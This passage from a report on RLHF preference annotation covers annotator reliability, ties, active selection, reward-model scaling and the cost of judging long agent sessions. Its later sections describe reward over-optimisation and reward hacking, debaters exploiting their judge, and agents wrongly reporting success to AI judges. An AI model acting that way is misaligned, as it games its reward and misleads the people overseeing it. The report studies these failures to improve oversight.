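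Advanced programmers also resolved more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% against 17%), although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of this rise, but showing annotators their past mistakes takes little effort and seems worth trying.

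Better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Asking several people doesn't help much if they all miss the same thing. If three annotators run the same simple test and it misses an error, they will agree, and the developer will treat the wrong label as reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents trained on such flawed supervision will make systematic errors that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch. Skywork's earlier finding that human labels became far more useful once annotators could search, run code and consult language models suggests that the money is better spent on fewer judgments from well-equipped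 annotators.

### Annotators who look unreliable

Annotators differ too, and a developer can model this by giving each one a reliability parameter. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, this parameter, k, multiplies the margin in the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator with a k of 0 answers at random. When the margin is 1, an annotator with a k of 1 picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and one with a k of 2 picks it 88% of the time.

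*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that sending every comparison to the person with the highest k can be the wrong choice. If someone always picks the better option, their answers reveal which option is better but not by how much. Occasional mistakes reveal more about the size of the gap, because people make them more often when the gap is small.

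One answer's Fisher information about a pair's margin is k²p(1 − p). When the margin is 2.4, an answer from someone with a k of 1 provides 0.076, more than twice the 0.032 from someone with a k of 2. When the margin is 0.5, the answer from the more reliable person, with a k of 2, is over three times as informative.

In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, 21 people of varying reliability compared restaurants. Asking the person whose answer would be most informative led to more accurate estimates than always asking the most reliable person. The more accurate method used reliable people first, to determine which features were good or bad, and then less reliable people, to determine how much each feature mattered.

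Reliability can also vary by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers who each knew one part of a task. Choosing teachers at random gave a final reward of 259 on a walking task, while sending each comparison to the teacher who knew most about it gave 890. Some comparisons fell outside everyone's expertise, so no choice of teacher could make those answers reliable. The simulation also gave the algorithm each teacher's true expertise, which a developer wouldn't have.

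Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added a price for asking each person and let the system decide when to ask anyone. In a simulated paper-recommendation task, the system earned more reward when it could choose whom to ask than when the person was picked at random.

All three studies assume that everyone wants the same thing and that people differ only in how well they express it. If that is false, a reliability score can make a minority view look like noise. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer concise answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and each annotator follows their own preference 90% of the time. Half of the comparisons are about length, and half are about accuracy, where everyone agrees on what is better. An annotator from the minority gives the majority's preferred answer on 90% of the accuracy pairs and 10% of the length pairs,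 or 50% overall, the same as someone answering at random.

If the developer removes these annotators, the share of answers that favour concise responses rises from 74% to 90%. Agreement between annotators also rises, so the data look cleaner. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights labels instead of removing annotators. It jointly estimates each annotator's reliability and a single true preference for each pair, then gives consistent labels more influence in training. This should help with careless annotators, but it would also reduce the minority's influence.

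The developer can distinguish the two cases by showing annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. A person answering at random repeats an answer half the time, while the minority annotator in the example does so 82% of the time. Twenty repeated pairs would usually be enough to tell them apart.

There is good evidence that much disagreement reflects real differences in preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed on which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and coded the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in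 the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. The coding involves judgment, and the coders agreed only moderately, but the gap between length and errors is wide in both samples.

The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so no training method can recover those disagreements from it.

A single reward model can't represent such differences fully even with all the data. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when a population is a mixture of groups with different preferences, one Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or flexibility removes. The extra prediction loss is at least

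2ρK × variance of the groups' average choice probabilities

where K is the number of groups and every group makes up at least a share ρ of the population. With two equal groups that pick an option 90% and 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and the extra loss is at least 0.32. For comparison, guessing 50/50 on every pair gives a total loss of 0.69. With groups at 75% and 65%, the minimum extra loss is just 0.005.

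The error is in predicting what a particular person will choose. For the 90% and 10% groups, a single model can correctly predict that the population splits evenly, but that prediction fits neither group. Shen, Yao and colleagues instead fit several reward models and learn to choose among them based on the prompt and other context.

Whether the developer should want this depends on the purpose of the annotations. Liu and colleagues note that the target could be an average preference, a group's preference, an individual's preference, or a compromise designed to be robust. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines whether annotators should be representative of the public, and whether developers should remove those who give too many unexpected answers. It finds that developers answer such questions very differently and often leave their reasons partly or wholly unstated. A developer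 who wants to know whether code works can reasonably drop people who are often wrong, but that reason doesn't apply when the question is how blunt a model should be.

### Pairs that people call equal

Ties are the easiest evidence to lose. Suppose annotators compare a response with headings against one in plain text, for 1,000 pairs. They call 800 pairs equal, prefer the headings in 150 and prefer the plain text in 50. If the developer drops the ties, 75% of the remaining answers favour headings, which implies a margin of 1.1 in log-odds. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 55% and a margin of 0.2. Dropping the ties makes headings look more than five times as important as they are, so the language model is trained to favour them strongly even though annotators called most pairs equal.

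Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in real reward models. They took pairs that most MultiPref annotators had called ties and recorded the probability of winning that each model gave to the response it preferred. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork averaged 76%, not far below its 84% average on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels averaged 66% on ties and 79% on agreed pairs. Training on every annotator's answer lowered these figures to 58% and 67%, but the model still favoured one response on ties.

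When Shen, Yao and colleagues prepared data for MiCRo, they excluded pairs with identical ratings from both the training and test sets. This is a normal step, but a test set without ties can't show whether a model is overconfident about them.

A tie can mean that the annotator values the two responses equally, can't tell which is better, or has no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field has no tools yet for telling where an answer falls in that range. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would at least distinguish pairs that need no further annotation from pairs that need an expert.

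### When cheap feedback is enough

Many preferences are widely shared, so a model can often learn almost everything from cheap comparisons that it would learn from expensive ones. Most pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 didn't show diverging preferences, and the unavoidable error described by the MiCRo theorem almost disappears when groups are similar.

In the survey example, skipping the technical comparisons and buying 1,000 everyday ones gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the best split. But it also adds a bias equal to a tenth of the difference between the two groups. Skipping the technical comparisons therefore gives a smaller typical error only if the groups differ by less than about 10 points, and in this example they differ by 40.

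The allowance shrinks as the budget grows, because more data reduces the standard error but not the bias. With $100,000, a difference of more than about 1 point makes the cheap-only sample worse. The developer can't know the difference without judging some technical comparisons. With the 26 in the best split, the developer would easily detect a difference of 40 points but could miss one of 10.

Shared preferences also don't make an output easier to check. Everyone in the coding study presumably wanted code that met the requirements, but they still missed most of the silent defects. Cheap feedback is safest for qualities that people agree on and can check quickly, such as whether a response is in the right language.

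### The checks

A developer should start by drawing a random audit sample before any filter removes long pairs, ties or disagreements. Every candidate pair should have the same chance of selection, whatever its length, subject or price. Annotators should get as much time as each pair needs, and the developer should keep their answers out of training. In the survey example, 400 random pairs would cost about $760 and estimate the overall share with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. They would include only about 40 technical pairs, and a topic that makes up 0.5% of the pool would have a 13% chance of not appearing.

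Small topics therefore need a separate coverage check. For each topic and each group of annotators, the developer can compare its share of the pool with its share of the final training data, and count how many pairs were dropped because of time limits, ties or disagreement. The developer also needs to count people as well as answers, since 500 answers from two nurses mostly reflect those two nurses' views. The pool itself needs to be compared with real use, because weighting can't make up for kinds of prompts that the pool never included.

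Experts should then judge some of the pairs again, without seeing the first answer. Rechecking only the answers that annotators were unsure about isn't enough. In the coding study, rechecking only those with confidence below 4 would have reached 9 of the 43 misses.

Experts also make mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI judge of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, experts reviewing 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, would correct 44 errors and introduce 90 new ones. A second expert should therefore settle disagreements before anyone changes a label. Planting known errors also shows how often experts make each kind of mistake, so the developer can adjust the measured overall error rate, as with an AI judge.

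Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items to send to a more expensive rater. Their estimate starts from the cheap rating of every item. Where there is also an expert rating, it adds

(expert rating − cheap rating) / probability of selection

and then averages over all the items. Suppose a quick answer costs $1, an expert answer costs $10, and expert answers are evenly split between the two responses. If the two kinds of rater disagree on 10% of pairs, the best plan sends about 26% of pairs to experts. It costs 23% less than using experts alone for the same precision. If they disagree on more than about 23%, the quick answers are no help in this form, and experts should judge everything. When some pairs are much harder than others, Angelopoulos and colleagues send more of the hard ones to experts, in proportion to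 the square root of the expected squared error.

The correction works only if every pair has some chance of selection and the developer has recorded that chance. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pairs gives the rest no chance, but the developer can fix this by reserving part of the budget for random picks. If the rule chooses 9,000 pairs from a pool of 100,000, for example, the developer might draw another 1,000 at random from the remaining 91,000. Each random pick had a 1 in 91 chance of selection, so it represents 91 pairs, while each pair chosen by the rule represents only itself. A careless answer on a random pick therefore counts 91 times, which makes these pairs the ones that most need extra annotator time. The developer has to save the probabilities and the unselected pairs at the time of selection, because retraining the model changes the scores and makes the original chances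 hard to reconstruct.

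## Estimating what a larger budget would buy

A developer can predict how much additional comparisons would help by training reward models on growing shares of its existing data, plotting their performance, and extending the curve. The curve usually flattens quickly, but how quickly depends on where the data came from and what the developer measures.

### What a doubling adds

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. In *WebGPT*, a year later, each doubling added about 1.8 points. Anthropic's early reward models also improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

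A fixed gain per doubling means each extra comparison adds less than the one before. At 1.1 points per doubling, another 1,000 comparisons add about 0.29 points to a dataset of 5,000, but only 0.03 points to a dataset of 50,000.

Money is sometimes better spent on a larger reward model than on more comparisons. In the summary experiments, doubling the parameters added about 1.8 points, a bigger gain than from doubling the data. In *WebGPT*, it added only 0.4 points. A larger model needs no extra annotators, so it makes sense to try one before ordering many more comparisons.

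These models are very old, and later work found no standard rate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested four public datasets with models of up to 7 billion parameters. SafeRLHF, the dataset with the steepest curve, gave an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, depending on the model. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. SafeRLHF was the best source for safety at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. While building Skywork's reward models, Liu and colleagues also found that combining nearly all the popular open datasets gave worse results than their own curated mixture.

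How much more data helps also depends on the kind of judgment. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as the preferences. With more data, the models steadily got better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers. On questions with a known right answer, mainly the larger models improved. Subjective preferences showed no clear trend. The researchers attribute this to style affecting the models' scores less as the models grew, while some of the subjective tests favor longer or richer answers.

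A developer needs to measure its own curve of reward model accuracy against dataset size, which takes a lot of test data. With 1,000 test comparisons, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain from doubling the training data in the summary experiments. Testing every reward model on the same pairs cancels some of that error when comparing them. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone releasing a dataset should report how much training on all of it improves on training on 10% to 25% of it, and a buyer could ask a vendor for the same figure.

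### The price of five more points

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons that cost $1 each and wants a reward model that is five points more accurate. The data must grow by a factor of

2^(points wanted / points per doubling)

At 1.1 points per doubling, that requires about 23 times the data (2^4.5), and the extra comparisons cost about $1.1 million. A selection rule that needs only one-sixth as many comparisons as random selection, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6).

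| Points per doubling | Data needed for five more points | Value of a sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23 times as much | 2.8 points |
| 1.8 | 6.9 times as much | 4.7 points |
| 2.4 | 4.2 times as much | 6.2 points |

If the two gains added up, the developer in the first row could get the full five points by combining the rule with about four times the data, but there are several reasons to expect less.

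A selection rule takes the most useful pairs first. Suppose the pool has 300,000 pairs, and training on the rule's first 50,000 works as well as training on all of them. Paying to label another 100,000 from the same pool then adds almost nothing, and the developer has to generate new prompts and responses to make further progress.

Accuracy also has a ceiling. If annotators pick the higher-scoring response 72% of the time, no reward model can predict their individual choices more often than that, and both methods improve more slowly as they approach that limit. The selected pairs may also take longer to judge, or get noisier answers, than the random pairs used for the original curve. ActiveUltraFeedback's saving was for DPO with an AI judge, so it may not apply to a reward model's accuracy at all.

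### When a higher score makes a worse model

The developer wants a more accurate reward model only as a means to a better language model. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less and less while the predicted quality stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

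This is over-optimisation. The language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and those outputs become more common as training continues.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the decline sets in. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. In one test, they sampled n responses and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. The true reward followed

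d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors take over.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain in quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain falls to zero when d is 5, and beyond that the output is worse than before training. Halving β would double the peak gain.

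Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation, but they could not identify a simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In their experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the trade-off between true reward and distance from that model. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

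Accuracy on a test set can't show how soon the decline will come. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that training encourages. Two reward models might both be right on 75% of test pairs, but if one makes scattered mistakes and the other overrates confident answers with invented references, training against the second will produce many more invented references.

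Over-optimisation is another reason to buy comparisons in rounds, on fresh outputs each time. The results in *WebGPT* hint that fresh outputs matter. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, but its reinforcement learning answers only 58% of the time, although both methods used the same reward model. One explanation its developers suggest is that the reward model had learned mainly from imitation and best-of-n answers, so it was easier to exploit with reinforcement learning. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round helps less than the one before.

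### How far a given dataset can take a model

If too much training does harm, the developer needs to know how much a dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the most complete answer so far. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that training allows from the starting model.

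The formula comes from assuming that the true scores of all possible responses follow a bell curve. The best of 100 random responses is then about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. In general, the best of n is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average.

Two things limit how large n can be. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this picture they reveal nothing about any others, so at best the developer can find the top response among those 2M. Picking the best of n also moves the model about ln n away from where it started, so a divergence of K allows roughly the best of e^K. The tighter limit decides the gain:

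gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. Aouad and colleagues also give a method that achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit once the dataset and K are large. It ranks a set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then chooses the highest-ranked relevant response.

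This suggests increasing K by the same amount as ln(pM). Doubling the data then justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence, whatever the dataset's size. Training less than this leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and training more risks over-optimisation.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward it reached. They fitted four kinds of curve to the results. The table gives the share of the variation each curve explains for the smallest reward model.

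| Gain grows with | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The researchers made the noisy labels by drawing each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Typical agreement between annotators implies a lower error rate, between 15% and 28%. The square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted well, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger datasets before the pattern becomes clear. Shen and colleagues had also found reward models fairly robust to reversed labels. With 30% reversed, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their usual accuracy. At the low end, a model that was right 70% of the time would be right only 55% of the time, which is a serious loss.

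The data don't distinguish the logarithmic curve from the square-root-logarithmic one for the smallest reward model, but the square-root-logarithmic curve fits significantly better for the two larger models with exact labels. The choice between them hardly matters for budgeting. If both curves give the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a tenfold increase to 3 million adds 37% of the gain between those points under the logarithmic curve and 30% under the other.

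The experiment added data in an unusual way, with 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who buys one or two comparisons on each of many prompts could see a different curve. The researchers also reweighted existing responses to imitate reinforcement learning, with similar results, but they didn't train a language model or use human labels.

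The theory assumes that nobody uses information about the scores to choose the pairs, so selection rules that learn between rounds could beat the limit. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. With 50,000 comparisons, every response relevant and K large enough not to matter, a rule whose only effect was to make each comparison as useful as six would raise the limit by only about 7.5%. Buying 23 times the data would raise it by about 13%.

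### Longer work costs more to judge

These forecasts are all in numbers of comparisons, but the same money buys fewer comparisons as models take on longer tasks. Short chats are still quick to judge. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute per item, although explaining their reasoning afterwards took about five times as long.

Sessions of someone using a computer take far longer to check. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking 850 recorded sessions against their instructions took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. The median task in the benchmark has 121 steps, and one wrong step can be easy to miss. In one recording, the finished logo has a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, but the later recolouring and export follow the instructions.

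In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled each session and senior reviewers settled disagreements. This took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 sessions, or about 47 minutes each. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI on professional work, experts took over an hour per comparison but agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

| Item to judge | Human time | Pay at $50 an hour | Items for $500,000 |
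|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 57 seconds | $0.79 | 632,000 |
| Computer session, one check | 15 minutes | $12.50 | 40,000 |
| Computer session, three annotators and review | 47 minutes | $39 | 12,700 |
| Professional work, one comparison | Over an hour | Over $50 | Under 10,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of judgments falls by a factor of at least 63, or about six halvings. A reward model would lose about 6.6 points of accuracy at the old rate of 1.1 points per halving, if that rate applied to such different work. The last row also underestimates the price, because many experts charge several times the $50 median. The two middle rows are for a verdict on a single session, but annotators would have to review two sessions to compare them.

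Better tools can reduce annotation time. In *Grana* (2026), annotators who scored robot videos directly needed 2.6 minutes per minute of footage. When they instead marked where each subtask ended and where the robot's actions were good or bad, they needed 1.5 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90% of their annotations, up from 76%. Annotation time still grows with the length of the video.

Mistakes can also become harder to find as a model improves. If 20% of its sessions fail, a developer has to check about 500 to collect 100 failures, which takes 125 hours at 15 minutes each. If 1% fail, the developer has to check about 10,000, which takes 2,500 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that people are especially likely to miss errors when errors are rare, so checking very accurate output can take more effort than checking mediocre output.

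### Why human preferences might keep pace

Developers facing these costs can have annotators share the work with an AI system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this approach by checking 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several people. Sending just those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so that figure may be slightly too high.

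They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to repeat its mistakes. With the evidence alone, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, with 29% fewer errors than the AI made by itself.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice. In a later round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer who offers annotators AI help should therefore keep some of them working without it, to check whether the help is still useful.

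Debate is another form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. With weighted voting among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

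These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate and found it no better than no help. Using weaker AI models as judges, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. They also describe 2026 experiments in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, and others in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

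Written principles could save the most human time, because people agree on a rule once and AI judges apply it to millions of outputs. People still have to write the rules, as Jain and colleagues note, and someone has to check that the AI judges apply them as intended. Votes that people have already cast can also help. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on human comparisons were better if they had first been trained on forum votes, especially when there were few comparisons.

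### Why they might fall behind

However, a reliable judgment costs more when annotators are less accurate, as well as when they are slower. For a majority vote to be right at least 95% of the time, five votes are enough if each annotator is independently right 85% of the time, but 29 are needed if that accuracy falls to 65%. The extra votes nearly cancel a sixfold saving from selection, even before counting the longer time each vote takes.

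A developer also gets the sixfold saving from a good selection rule only once, while the tasks keep getting longer. Longer tasks make each judgment cost more, so collecting the same number of judgments takes a growing budget. Improving quality steadily takes more judgments too, because the dataset must grow by the same factor for each equal gain.

AI judges are weakest on some of the sessions where people most need help. On *AgentHorizon*'s harder tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, averaged 80.9% accuracy across valid and invalid sessions. It caught 90% of the invalid sessions but also rejected 28% of the valid ones. *OSReward* found the opposite problem, that judges were too willing to believe an agent that wrongly reported success. On its hard cases, the best judge scored below 70%, and the average was 52%. Newer models may well do better, but a developer can't assume that a judge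 will make the same kinds of errors on different kinds of tasks.

People reviewing finished work can miss problems however much time they have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that looking at outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' mistakes, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. It also argues that thorough testing of multi-step agents is too expensive for most organisations that use them.

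Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed because human judgments about what people want are right by definition, however capable the AI becomes. Costs are rising fastest for a different kind of judgment, whether a piece of work is correct. Tests and computer-checked proofs can settle that for some code and mathematics, which leaves annotators free to judge tone, priorities and acceptable risk.

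Preference-based alignment can probably keep pace in those areas, and in any work where people with good tools can recognise a sound result. Its prospects are much worse for work such as a ten-year research strategy, whose flaws may not show until long after the model has been trained. Experts could compare two such strategies today, but they would mostly choose the one that looked more convincing, so collecting more comparisons would train the model to be convincing.
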